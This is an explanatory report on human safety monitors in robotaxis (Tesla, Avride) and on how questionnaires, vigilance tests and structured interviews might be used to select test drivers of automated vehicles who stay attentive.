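Some companies now use human supervisors in robotaxis that carry the public. Tesla launched its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat. Fortune (2025) reported that videos from the launch showed cars driving erratically and sometimes breaking traffic laws, even with a monitor on board.

According to Electrek (2025), the monitors in Austin sat in the passenger seat with a finger on a switch that could stop the car. They had no steering wheel or pedals, and stopping is not always the safest response. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla instead put drivers behind the wheel because it was operating the cars as Level 2 vehicles.

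In November 2025, Electrek reported that a passenger had filmed one of these Bay Area drivers asleep. Carscoops more cautiously called the driver "seemingly asleep" and relayed the passenger's claim that it happened at least three times. The evidence is one passenger's video and account. The driver was supervising a Level 2 system and so had broader responsibilities than a test driver, but drivers in both roles can become inattentive in much the same way.

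Crash totals are limited evidence of how well Tesla's monitors performed. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reported nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, or about one per 55,000 miles. Fortune (2026) gave a similar rate of one per 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes by mid-January. Tesla had redacted much of the information in its crash reports, and Jacobs noted that this made it difficult to separate software faults from late human interventions.

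Reports made public later show why the distinction matters. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of the crashes. In the first, the monitor had requested assistance, and the remote operator drove the car over a curb and into a metal fence. The monitor may have failed to stop the car in time, but the remote operator made the driving error. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* describes another incident that a monitor could hardly have prevented, in which a pickup truck hit a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign.

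The clearest official case involves Avride, which operates some of its robotaxis through Uber's app. In May 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 16 crashes involving Avride cars in Dallas and Austin. Insurance Journal's *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying the cars' performance may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles' paths, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects. One crash caused a minor injury.

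A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes but tried to intervene in only one, according to The Next Web. A list of crashes leaves out the failures that monitors corrected in time, so it can't show what share of failures Avride's monitors miss. Monitors who corrected 984 out of 1,000 dangerous failures could have produced the same list. The list also includes crashes in which other drivers turned into the robotaxis, Jones (2026) reported in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*.

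Collisions with stationary objects, including a Dumpster, are more troubling because a monitor should usually have had time to see the object. The monitors may have been inattentive, or they may have seen the object and expected the car to steer around it, like the drivers who hit an obstacle on the Swedish test track. Investigators would need video of the monitors' faces and a record of their control inputs to tell these explanations apart.

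According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, Avride said its incidents per mile had fallen. In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because earlier software could change lanes or merge without yielding. The recall confirms that the software had a dangerous fault, but does not explain why the monitors so rarely intervened.

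In January 2026, Tesla ran some of its Austin robotaxis without a monitor inside but with staff following in chase cars, according to The Drive. The Austin robotaxis have since become fully driverless, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. With the monitor removed, Tesla no longer has to keep that person attentive, but nobody is in the driver's seat to correct the failures that remain.

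## Questionnaires and attention tests: what they measure and predict

AVSC recommends questionnaires for finding test drivers who expect the automation to fail but names none, so each company has to choose its own. Psychologists measure this mindset as several separate traits: general trust in machines, tendency to become complacent, interest in technology, proneness to boredom, everyday lapses of attention, and capacity for sustained attention. AVSC's wording mainly concerns trust and interest in technology, but the mindset is meant to keep drivers watching, which has more to do with the other traits.

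The table lists the main instruments, with a paraphrased item from each.

| What it measures | Instrument | Length | Typical item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trust in machines | Propensity to Trust Machines questionnaire | 6 statements | I trust a machine unless something gives me cause for doubt | 1 to 5 each; high means trusting |
| Readiness to become complacent | Complacency-Potential Rating Scale | 20 statements, 16 of them scored | A cash machine is a safer place to deposit money than a bank counter | 1 to 5 each, 16 to 80 in total; high means more prone to complacency |
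| Readiness to become complacent | Monitoring half of the 2019 revision | 5 statements | There is little point in watching automation all the time | 1 to 5 each; high means less inclined to monitor |
| Interest in technology | Affinity for Technology Interaction scale | 9 statements | I enjoy working out how a technical system functions | 1 to 6 each, averaged; high means interested |
| Proneness to boredom | Boredom Proneness Scale | 28 statements | Time drags for me | True or false, or 1 to 7 in later versions; high means easily bored |
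| Everyday lapses of attention | Cognitive Failures Questionnaire | 25 questions | How often do you read something and find you took none of it in? | 0 to 4 each, 0 to 100 in total; high means more lapses |
| Capacity for sustained attention | Vigilance tests, such as the WAFV test for train drivers | One long watch | Respond to signals that seldom appear | Speed and accuracy |

The usefulness of a questionnaire or attention test for hiring depends on its predictive validity, the correlation between scores at selection and later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the score does not predict performance, and 1 or −1 means it predicts performance perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in performance that the score accounts for, so a score with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%.

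To measure a test's predictive validity for test drivers, a company would give the test to applicants, hire them without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with how many failures each driver missed over the following months. None of the studies below did this. Most compare scores with performance on a laboratory task or with answers to other questions.

### Trust and readiness to become complacent

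Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale for aviation in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They argued that overconfidence in automation is only a potential for complacency, and that it leads pilots to neglect their instruments when combined with other conditions, such as heavy workload, fatigue or inexperience with the equipment. Observing this neglect requires a monitoring task, because a questionnaire can measure only the potential for it.

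The researchers wrote 100 statements about automation, from which four readers familiar with pilots' incident reports chose 20. Four of the 20 are fillers that help show whether people are answering conscientiously. The other 16 concern cash machines, medical scanners, cruise control, aircraft landing systems and other devices. When 139 students completed the questionnaire, their scores ranged from 40 to 75 and averaged about 58.

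Singh and colleagues reported an internal consistency of 0.90, which would mean that the statements measure much the same thing with little random error. Their own factor analysis contradicts this. Factor analysis looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and the strongest group in this one had an eigenvalue of 3.05, meaning that it accounted for about as much variation as three of the 16 statements would on their own. The internal consistency of a 16-item questionnaire can then be at most:

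(16 / 15) × (1 − 1 / 3.05) = 0.72

Merritt and colleagues, who revised the scale in 2019, measured a reliability of 0.74 for the 12 statements that appear in the original paper. This is adequate for research but rather low for deciding whether to hire someone. Several statements are also dated, such as those about library card catalogs and programming a video recorder.

Little evidence links the scale to real monitoring. In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh (1993) had 24 people who were not pilots do a simulated flight task in which they had to notice faults that the automation missed. Among people with high complacency scores, those with higher scores detected fewer failures (r = −0.42). If about half of the participants counted as high scorers, this correlation comes from about 12 people. Its 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.80 to 0.20,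 so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

Merritt and colleagues gave the old scale and ten new statements to 475 people recruited online. The new statements formed two groups, one about using automation to lighten one's workload and the other about whether automation needs watching. Participants also rated how often they would check automation when they had a lot to do, in five imagined situations such as riding in a self-driving car.

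The old scale and the new workload statements barely correlated with how often people expected to check (−0.08 and −0.07). The monitoring statements correlated much more strongly (−0.38). A high monitoring score means agreeing that automation needs little watching, and a high value on the outcome means expecting to check more often, so the negative correlation shows that people who see little point in monitoring expect to do less of it. Merritt and colleagues' account of this result is confusing because in one place they write that people with high monitoring scores were less complacent.

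This correlation is unsurprising, and it is not evidence about behavior. Someone who has just agreed that watching automation wastes time is likely to say, a few minutes later, that they would not watch it much. Their answers would probably correlate less with what they actually do.

The monitoring statements also fit a test driver's job poorly. Merritt and colleagues set many of them in busy situations because they expected almost everyone to say they would monitor carefully if they had nothing else to do. Monitoring is a test driver's only duty, so an applicant can truthfully say that they would neglect automation when busy and still watch the road closely on the job.

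General trust in machines correlated only weakly with expected checking (−0.15). Merritt and colleagues also measured "high expectations", the belief that automated systems perform almost perfectly, which correlated at −0.25. This belief is close to the naive confidence that AVSC wants to exclude, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in expected checking.

Trust in a particular system may be more informative than trust in machines generally. In two experiments by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Those who trusted the system more monitored it less effectively. On the Swedish test track, only drivers who reported high trust in the automation hit the obstacle.

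NHTSA's *Pre-Drive Questionnaire*, which the agency uses in research on driving automation, has a trust scale of this kind. Participants rate 12 statements about a named system from 1 to 7, such as whether they are wary of it or find it dependable. An applicant who has never ridden in a company's prototype cannot answer such questions meaningfully, so these scales are more useful for tracking drivers after they start work than for choosing them.

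In *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) pooled research for the US Air Force on which traits predict how well people work with automation. They wanted to include complacency, the trait closest to what AVSC wants to screen for, but too few studies had measured comparable outcomes.

### Interest in technology

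AVSC asks for an affinity for technology, a phrase that almost exactly matches the name of the Affinity for Technology Interaction scale. People with high scores enjoy exploring technical systems and finding out how they work. The scale has no statement about watching a system for errors, so an engineer who looks for faults and an enthusiast who assumes there are none could both score high.

A survey with a similar measure suggests that people who are more interested in new technology tend to understand automated driving better and trust it more. Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024), in *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving*, surveyed 211 licensed drivers from a German research institute's panel. They used four questions to measure technology readiness, the willingness to adopt new technology, and then asked participants to judge whether statements about Level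 3 automation were correct.

Drivers with high technology readiness answered more of the statements correctly. They also considered automated driving safer, trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Their higher scores came mainly from three statements about operating the system, such as whether it is always available. Metz and colleagues suggest that this knowledge came from using cruise control and similar features, not from a deeper understanding of the technology.

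A company that selects test drivers for interest will probably get people who learn the system's controls quickly, but they may start out more trusting than other applicants. The survey did not measure monitoring, so it cannot show whether their knowledge would compensate for their trust.

### Boredom and everyday lapses

Boredom is an obvious risk in a job that consists mostly of uneventful driving. Airline crews who reported their own mistakes often blamed boredom, complacency or lapsing attention, according to *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002). The crews linked these states to quiet, repetition and familiarity, and often they were not tired.

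The evidence on whether a boredom questionnaire can identify such people in advance is confusing. According to Brady and colleagues, earlier research found that easily bored people have more failures of sustained attention. But when they pooled studies of people working with automation, they reported a correlation of +0.31 between boredom proneness and performance, which would mean that easily bored people did better. They explain the result by boredom's known connection with vigilance, as though the correlation were negative. They may have scored the questionnaire in reverse, but the figure is not safe evidence in either direction.

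Selecting the applicants who are least prone to boredom could also be a mistake. *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of Indian bus drivers in which crashes were associated with both very high and very low susceptibility to boredom. Drivers at one extreme may lose attention or fall asleep, while those at the other may seek out risk. If test drivers follow a similar pattern, a company should avoid applicants at both ends of the scale. An ordinary correlation would miss this pattern because the two ends would cancel out.

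The Cognitive Failures Questionnaire covers absentmindedness in daily life, such as forgetting why one entered a room. It seems relevant because lapses are a large part of the vigilance decrement. Brady and colleagues treat it as related to the Attentional Control Scale, on which people rate how well they can focus and shift their attention. Across the studies they pooled, self-rated attentional control correlated at 0.28 with performance on monitoring tasks. In one experiment they describe, by Levulis, DeLucia and Kim, participants monitored several simulated drones, and those who rated their attentional control higher did better.

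A correlation of 0.28 is respectable for a questionnaire, but this one relies on people knowing and admitting how absentminded they are. Everyday lapses happen mostly while people are busy with something else, so someone who forgets appointments because they are absorbed in their work might still watch a road well.

DeVries's 2001 thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, tested how three traits together (complacency potential, boredom proneness and cognitive failures) related to people's monitoring of automation. DeVries concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent. The abstract does not identify which trait matters most, so it is little help in choosing among the questionnaires.

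### Ability and personality

Broader traits have been easier to study because many experiments include an intelligence test or a standard personality questionnaire. The table gives the correlations Brady and colleagues found between these traits and performance on monitoring tasks, such as vigilance tests.

| Trait | Correlation with monitoring performance | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
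| Fluid intelligence (solving new problems) | 0.40 | 16% |
| Task-focused coping (dealing with stress by working on the problem) | 0.34 | 12% |
| Avoidance coping (dealing with stress by ignoring the problem) | −0.33 | 11% |
| Working memory | 0.31 | 10% |
| Self-rated attentional control | 0.28 | 8% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | 4% |
| Extraversion | −0.15 | 2% |
| Neuroticism | −0.15 | 2% |
| Agreeableness and openness to experience | Not significant | – |

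Measured abilities predict monitoring performance better than personality does. People with more working memory, the capacity to hold and process information for a task, may monitor better because they stay more alert during long periods when nothing happens.

The personality figures may be too low. Brady and colleagues found that research on automation often relies on short personality questionnaires, some with only ten items, and that many studies do not report how reliable these are. Unreliable measurement weakens correlations, so a full-length questionnaire might predict monitoring somewhat better.

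Because these correlations are small, small experiments produce contradictory results. Singh found no relationship between extraversion and monitoring among 24 people. With so few participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.40 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would almost always miss the pooled estimate of −0.15.

The best traits depend on what the company asks its drivers to do. Conscientious people do better at monitoring but slightly worse at multitasking. Every study found a negative relationship between conscientiousness and multitasking, but the pooled correlation was only −0.07. Extraversion and neuroticism also matter little, since each accounts for only 2% of the variation in performance.

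Singh also found that participants who reported feeling energetic at the start detected more failures of consistently reliable automation than those who felt less energetic. A company cannot select for this at hiring, because the same person may feel energetic on one shift and not on the next.

### Predicting a long watch from a short test

Matthews, Shaw, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues have tried to predict vigilance more directly. They argued that no single trait predicts it well, and combined several kinds of measure. People do a battery of short, demanding tasks and report how engaged or stressed they felt and how they coped. The researchers then test how well the combined results predict performance on a longer watch.

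A few minutes of hard mental work may reveal how someone will react when the same demand lasts much longer. The evidence partly supports this. According to Brady and colleagues, experiments by Matthews, Shaw and others found that fluid intelligence predicted monitoring performance and that coping style correlated moderately with it, including in a simulated battlefield.

The coping results need some caution. The usual questionnaire, by Matthews and Campbell, covers how people deal with a particular task. Someone who gave up halfway through a task and then completes the questionnaire will report avoidance, so the answer partly describes the performance it is supposed to predict. An employer can avoid this by measuring coping during a short test battery and vigilance on another day.

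A company could instead give every applicant a 40-minute vigilance test, which would be long enough to capture the usual decline. But one session measures an individual less reliably than it measures a group. Suppose the test contains 32 hazards, one every 75 seconds, and one candidate misses 5% in the long run while another misses 10%. In a single session, the better candidate would still have about a 30% chance of missing at least as many hazards as the worse one.

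Adding hazards would make the score more precise but the test less like the job. No hiring test can reproduce failures as rare as those in a mature program, so a vigilance test measures the ability to keep watching for fairly frequent events.

Attention may also matter after a first failure. *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* examines cognitive lock-up, in which someone dealing with one failure is slow to respond to the next. EHS Today reports that lock-up was related to working memory and the ability to sustain attention. Lock-up is less of a concern in a prototype car than in a control room or cockpit, because the driver usually ends the problem by taking control.

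### What railways test

Train companies already select drivers for a job in which a missed signal can kill. In Britain, a candidate usually goes through a written application, psychometric tests, tests of coordination, two interviews and a medical examination. Calvert and colleagues report that employers arrange these stages so that as many unsuitable applicants as possible drop out early, and cite an estimate that companies reject about 300 applicants for each post.

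The tests cover several abilities that a test driver needs:

- In the WAFV vigilance test, candidates watch for infrequent signals over an extended period.
- The Group Bourdon test and the Test of Everyday Attention assess whether candidates can pick out relevant information and divide their attention between sources.
- In the Adaptive Tachistoscopic Traffic Test, candidates have to take in traffic scenes and anticipate what matters in them.
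- A two-part trainability test covers learning rules and applying them to problems such as diagnosing a fault.
- Other tests measure reaction time and coordination between the hands.

Railways also control how employers use the tests. Test administrators need recognized qualifications, and employers should arrange audits of their procedures. A result is normally valid for five years, unless a major life event may have changed the driver's abilities or behavior. AVSC's mindset evaluation has none of these safeguards.

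The vigilance test is the closest match to a test driver's work, because it measures how well people keep watch rather than their opinions about watching. But Calvert and colleagues report no correlations between any of these tests and later safety on the railway. Train companies' use of a test is a reason to consider it, but it isn't evidence that the test works. A train driver also controls the speed and brakes throughout the journey, which provides feedback that someone supervising an automated car doesn't get.

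### What to look for in the person in charge of an automated bus

The University of the West of England review by Calvert and colleagues comes closer to the test driver's situation. They wrote it for a British project on automated buses, to help decide how operators should recruit, test and train the onboard employee who supervises the bus and drives it if necessary.

The review starts with the requirements for ordinary bus drivers and considers how automation would change them. Maintaining concentration and resisting fatigue become especially important. Conscientiousness still matters, partly because a less conscientious employee might be tempted to do something else during the shift. Calvert and colleagues also suggest avoiding people with a strong appetite for risk, since they may take greater risks if they think the automation will protect them.

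They add four requirements that ordinary drivers do not have:

- taking back control rapidly in an emergency
- keeping up driving skills that they seldom use
- switching confidently between automated and manual driving
- understanding the automation and trusting it neither too much nor too little

Experienced bus drivers may not be the best candidates, because a driver who copes well with a busy route may still do badly when there is almost nothing to do. The review describes a driving-simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues that compared two kinds of fatigue. Some participants had to keep correcting the vehicle's course in gusts of wind, which caused active fatigue. Others only monitored an automated vehicle, which caused passive fatigue. Thirty minutes was enough to produce either state, but only passive fatigue made people worse at braking or steering in an emergency.

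Calvert and colleagues consider simulators useful for testing these abilities. An assessor can record how a candidate handles a failure, track where they look, and ask afterward what they thought the automation was doing. Such a test resembles the job more than any questionnaire does, but it is too short to show whether a candidate would neglect the road after months of faultless trips.

The review is more useful as a list of what to test than as evidence of what works. It was a rapid search of the literature, little of which concerned automated buses. Its table of instruments includes trust scales, personality questionnaires and the train-driver tests, but gives no figures on how well they predict a supervisor's performance.

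### Answers that applicants can fake

An applicant for a test-driving job can easily tell which answers the employer wants. In NHTSA's trust scale, several statements express confidence in the system and others express suspicion of it. Someone who has read AVSC's document, or just the job advertisement, will know to agree with those that express suspicion. Unlike a research volunteer, an applicant may get a job by answering this way.

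Faking makes a questionnaire less predictive when applicants exaggerate by different amounts. If they all exaggerated equally, their ranking would stay the same. Suppose honest scores correlate at 0.38 with monitoring, and applicants add exaggeration that varies as much as the honest scores but is unrelated to those scores or to monitoring. The correlation then falls to 0.38 / √2, or about 0.27. The people who exaggerated most would also tend to get the highest scores, which is worrying in a job that requires them to report their own lapses.

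Employers can partly guard against careless and dishonest answers. Filler statements, like those in the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, help to identify careless answers but do little to catch a careful liar. Questions of fact are harder to fake, because an applicant cannot pass by sounding wary. In NHTSA's questionnaire, people mark 34 statements about a driving automation system as true or false, including one on whether it reacts to stationary objects, and rate how sure they are of each answer. But people who know a system's limits may still fail to act on that knowledge, as happened in the crashes on the Swedish test track.

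Attention tests offer the best protection against faking, because applicants can't pretend to detect a signal they missed. But applicants can practice, and Calvert and colleagues cite a commercial website that offers preparation for the train-driver tests. If practice improves scores without improving attention on the job, the applicants who prepared most will have an unfair advantage.

More fundamentally, attention tests measure what people can do when they try. Applicants know they are being tested and have good reason to concentrate for 40 minutes. Uber's operator in Tempe would probably have passed, because nothing in the investigation suggested that she was unable to watch the road. Questionnaires about attitudes and habits are meant to measure what people usually do, which is closer to what failed in Tempe, but applicants can fake their answers. Using both would help only partly, since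 an applicant who concentrates during the test and gives the expected answers would pass both.

### Distrust and needless takeovers

Even honest answers about trust may not show how watchful someone will be, because a person can distrust machines in general and still not bother to watch one. In Merritt and colleagues' survey, trust in machines correlated only weakly (0.16) with the belief that automation needs little watching, so a company that hires the least trusting applicants will not reliably get the most watchful ones.

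Brady and colleagues found that conscientious people did better at monitoring but also reported more trust in automation. Rejecting applicants because they trust automation could therefore exclude some who would supervise it most carefully.

Like any expectation of failure, distrust may also cause more needless takeovers without making the driver better at recognizing real failures. A driver who is suspicious at every junction, where the car looks likely to fail, can still glance at a phone on the straight roads in between.

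Some people seem distrustful only because they have had a bad experience. Brady and colleagues describe all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or is useless. People who think this way tend to start with more trust and lose it more steeply when the automation makes an error. They could seem suitably wary in the first weeks of testing, when an early prototype fails often. In Merritt and colleagues' survey, however, all-or-none thinking had no significant relationship with how often people expected to check (−0.09).

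A defender of AVSC's approach can reply that a needless takeover does little harm compared with a missed pedestrian. This is a good reason to want drivers who intervene readily, but a weaker reason to hire distrustful people, because a company can also instruct its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt and never penalize them for it.

Calvert and colleagues' requirement that trust be neither excessive nor insufficient seems more sensible than looking for the lowest trust score. It also fits AVSC's wording, which rules out naive confidence without requiring hostility to the technology. Of the questionnaire items, the monitoring statements from the revised scale come closest to what the job needs, since they concern the duty to watch rather than opinions of the machine.

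### Evidence from students and volunteers

Most of this research involved people unlike those who apply to be test drivers. The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale was developed with 139 students at one university, who received course credit. Merritt and colleagues paid 475 people 50 cents each to answer 60 questions online. Studies of people who supervise automation for a living are less common, but Bhana's *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots* examined pilots at a major US airline.

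A hiring test depends on differences between people, and these may be much smaller among applicants than in the general population. Researchers can reasonably argue that attention and trust are general human traits, so a relationship found in students should exist in drivers too. The prevalence effect, for example, is about as strong in professionals as in novices. But it affects nearly everyone, so its strength in professionals doesn't show that a test can distinguish between applicants.

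People who apply to work with self-driving cars probably share an interest in technology, and the company will already have rejected those with poor driving records. If the spread of scores among the remaining applicants is half as wide as in the research sample, a correlation of 0.38 shrinks to about 0.20. It shrinks because the applicants differ less from one another, even though the questionnaire would measure the trait just as accurately.

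Test driving also lasts much longer than the research did. Singh and colleagues had 44 of their students complete the questionnaire again after three months, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87. But the students had not spent those months watching a car drive itself almost perfectly, so test drivers' scores may be less stable.

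## Interviews that test whether a candidate expects failure

Asking candidates what they did when something failed reveals more than asking whether they agree that machines can fail. AVSC recommends a series of interviews but does not explain how to conduct them. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms a general impression. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) reports that twelve meta-analyses have found structured interviews superior to unstructured ones.

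### Building a structured interview

Levashina and colleagues use a 1997 framework that divides interview structure into 15 components, seven about what interviewers ask and eight about how they evaluate the answers.

Designing the interview starts with a job analysis, which identifies what people have to do well in the job. One method is to collect critical incidents, which are times when someone did the job notably well or badly. According to *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence*, a commentary on hiring research, it is easy to turn these incidents into interview questions. A company that tests self-driving cars could use its own takeovers and near misses, along with published cases such as the Tempe crash.

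The designer then groups the incidents into dimensions, the qualities that the interview will score. A useful dimension describes behavior, such as "looks for failures after a long run of success" or "speaks up when a colleague breaks a safety rule". AVSC's terms are broader. "Motivation", for example, could mean wanting to prevent crashes, work with new technology or earn a steady wage, so a company has to decide which it is looking for.

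Interviewers then ask every candidate the same questions in the same way, with little or no improvised prompting. Each question needs an anchored scale, which describes a typical answer for several of the possible scores. Interviewers take notes, score each answer as soon as they hear it, and don't discuss candidates with each other until they have finished. The company then combines the scores using a rule it set in advance.

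The ban on discussion keeps the ratings independent, which makes a second interviewer worthwhile. Suppose that 60% of the variation in one interviewer's scores reflects real differences between candidates and the rest is that interviewer's own error. This gives the scores a reliability of 0.60. If two equally good interviewers make unrelated errors, their average score has a reliability of:

(2 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

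If the second interviewer simply agrees with the first, the reliability stays at 0.60.

Few interviews include all of these components. Levashina and colleagues examined 104 structured interviews described in articles and book chapters from 1997 to 2010, which had about six components on average. About 70% started from a job analysis and about two-thirds used anchored scales, but only 45% had more than one interviewer and 4% prohibited discussion between interviews. So a company can call its interview structured while omitting most of the safeguards.

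Small talk before the questions can also undermine the interview's structure. Levashina and colleagues describe an experiment in which the first impressions interviewers formed during small talk were related to the ratings they later gave. They suggest limiting or standardizing it, although interviewers may dislike this.

### Past behavior and hypothetical situations

A past-behavior question is about what a candidate did in a real situation, while a situational question is about what the candidate would do in a hypothetical one.

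Past-behavior questions ask candidates what they did in a real situation, and an employer can sometimes check the answer with a former manager. But few applicants will have supervised a prototype car, so the questions have to cover other equipment, such as a forklift or a hospital monitor.

These questions are also demanding for candidates. *Structured interviews* (Huffcutt and Murphy, 2023) lists five mental steps in answering: understanding the question, searching memory, choosing the best experience, recalling its details and turning them into a spoken account. The search is harder in occupations where difficult situations are rare. Candidates asked about equipment that had always worked until it failed must recall a rare event, so a thin answer may reflect poor recall rather than a lack of caution. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest guiding candidates through the memory in small steps, as lawyers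 do with eyewitnesses.

They also warn that a question's wording can determine whether candidates describe their usual behavior or their best. A company hiring test drivers needs to know their usual behavior, since almost anyone can concentrate for a short time. "Tell me about the most recent time" is therefore a better opening than "Tell me about a time you were particularly effective".

Situational questions don't depend on a candidate's past experience, and they let the company describe the exact circumstances that worry it, such as a long run of faultless trips. But a good answer shows only that the candidate knows what a careful driver would do, and that knowledge did not prevent the crashes on the Swedish test track.

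Research on how candidates present themselves doesn't clearly favor past-behavior or situational questions. Levashina and colleagues pooled four studies with 467 participants and found that people promoted themselves about half a standard deviation more when answering past-behavior questions. Earlier work by Levashina and Campion found more deception, such as inventing or embellishing experiences, in answers to situational questions. Another meta-analysis found a smaller gap between the ratings of white applicants and those of Black and Hispanic applicants in past-behavior interviews (0.10 standard deviations) than in situational ones (0.20).

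Using both past-behavior and situational questions makes sense for test drivers. A past-behavior question can show how a candidate responded to a real failure, while a situational question can cover months of supervising a reliable car, which most candidates have never done.

### How well interviews predict performance

For years, the standard figures on hiring methods came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares them with the team's 2022 estimates. Both sets of figures are correlations with overall job performance.

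| Type of interview | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation across settings | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

If interview scores had no correlation with performance, 50% of the higher-scoring half of a large group of candidates would be above-average performers. If scores and performance follow normal curves, a correlation of 0.19 raises this to 56%, and 0.42 raises it to 64%. A good structured interview is therefore useful, but it still misjudges many people.

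The older estimates were higher mainly because of a statistical correction. If employers hire people for their high interview scores, those employees' scores vary less than all applicants' scores, which weakens the correlation, as it does with questionnaires. Researchers correct for this range restriction to estimate how well the interview would work across all applicants.

The 1998 figures relied on *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), which analyzed 245 correlations from 86,311 people. For structured interviews, the average correlation was 0.28 before correction. Correcting for inconsistency in performance ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. But the second correction used information from only 14 of the 245 studies.

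Sackett and colleagues argue that these few studies were unrepresentative. Researchers usually measure range restriction in studies that follow applicants after hiring, where it can be large. About 80% of hiring studies instead test people who already have the job. Their employers rarely used the interview under study to hire them, so there is little restriction to correct. Applying the large correction to every study therefore exaggerated the results.

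Newer data also changed the estimates. A 2014 meta-analysis led by Huffcutt found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.36 for structured interviews, up from 0.28 in the older data, and 0.13 for unstructured ones, down from 0.21. This helps explain why the estimate for unstructured interviews fell so much further.

Sackett and colleagues updated several other estimates in 2023 but left both interview figures unchanged. Their method remains controversial. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the ranking of hiring methods misleading because only some of its figures are corrected for range restriction. They also object to comparing interviews, which are a method, with traits such as intelligence, and want a separate validity estimate for each quality that interviews measure. This criticism weakens the claim that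 structured interviews are the best hiring method, but it matters less for the gap between structured and unstructured interviews, because Sackett and colleagues treated both types in much the same way.

A company cannot assume that its own interview achieves the average validity of 0.42, because results vary widely. Huffcutt and Murphy point out that the validity of structured interviews varies more than that of other leading methods, from about 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. They suspect that differences in structure, wording and type of job explain some of this variation. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's team agreed that the variation matters as well as the average.

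Most of this research measures performance by supervisors' ratings, which may not reflect how well a test driver watches the road. Uber's operator in Tempe, for example, had earned a performance reward. An interview could accurately predict who earns such rewards without predicting which drivers would miss failures. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* argues that interviews are more valid when they measure the same thing as the job outcome, so a company would need to design its questions around monitoring.

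Sackett and colleagues also could not establish whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced applicants as for experienced ones. Most people who apply to supervise a prototype will be new to the job.

### Three questions for a test driver

The following example turns AVSC's qualities into three questions. It is not industry practice, and nobody has tested whether the questions predict how well test drivers work.

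1. "Tell me about the most recent time that equipment you relied on failed after it had always worked. How did you notice?" The interviewer then asks every candidate what they did next and what they changed afterward.
2. "You have supervised the same car on the same route for 200 trips and never needed to take over. You are about to start trip 201. What will you watch for, and what would make you take over?"
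3. "You are in the passenger seat recording faults while the car drives itself. Your colleague behind the wheel picks up a phone. What do you do?"

The equipment question covers both affinity for technology and confidence in it. A candidate with a healthy interest in how things work will usually want to know why the equipment failed. A good answer also describes a lasting change the candidate made, such as testing a backup alarm every month. A candidate who blames the failure on bad luck and changed nothing should get a low score.

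The phone question covers motivation and communication. AVSC prohibits the driver from using personal devices while the vehicle is moving and says either member of a two-person crew must be free to raise any concern. A strong candidate would immediately tell the driver to put the phone down, watch the road in the meantime, and report the incident afterward, while a weak one would wait for a break to avoid an argument.

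The table gives sample answers to the question about the 201st trip. Interviewers can give a 2 or a 4 to answers that fall between these samples.

| Score | Sample answer | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | "By then I'd know the car really well. I'd keep an eye on things, but if it had a problem, I'd expect it to warn me." | Treats the clean record as proof and relies on an alarm |
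| 3 (middling) | "Two hundred good trips doesn't mean it's perfect. I'd stay focused the whole way and treat it like my first trip." | Expects failure, but names nothing to look for and no point at which to act |
| 5 (strong) | "I'd ask what's changed since yesterday, like the software or any roadwork. Then I'd look for things it hasn't dealt with yet, maybe someone crossing in the middle of the block. Coming up to a light, I'd pick a spot where it should already be slowing down. If it isn't, I brake. The long straight bit is where I'd get lazy, so I'd have to keep checking myself there." | Names likely sources of failure, sets a point for taking over, and recognizes when attention may slip |

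The middling answer is closest to AVSC's wording, since the candidate clearly expects that the car might fail. It gets only a 3 because anyone can promise to stay focused. The strong answer includes a plan, which is harder for a candidate to produce if they haven't thought about the problem. It also fits the job, because AVSC recommends briefing drivers before trips on software updates and the system's known limitations.

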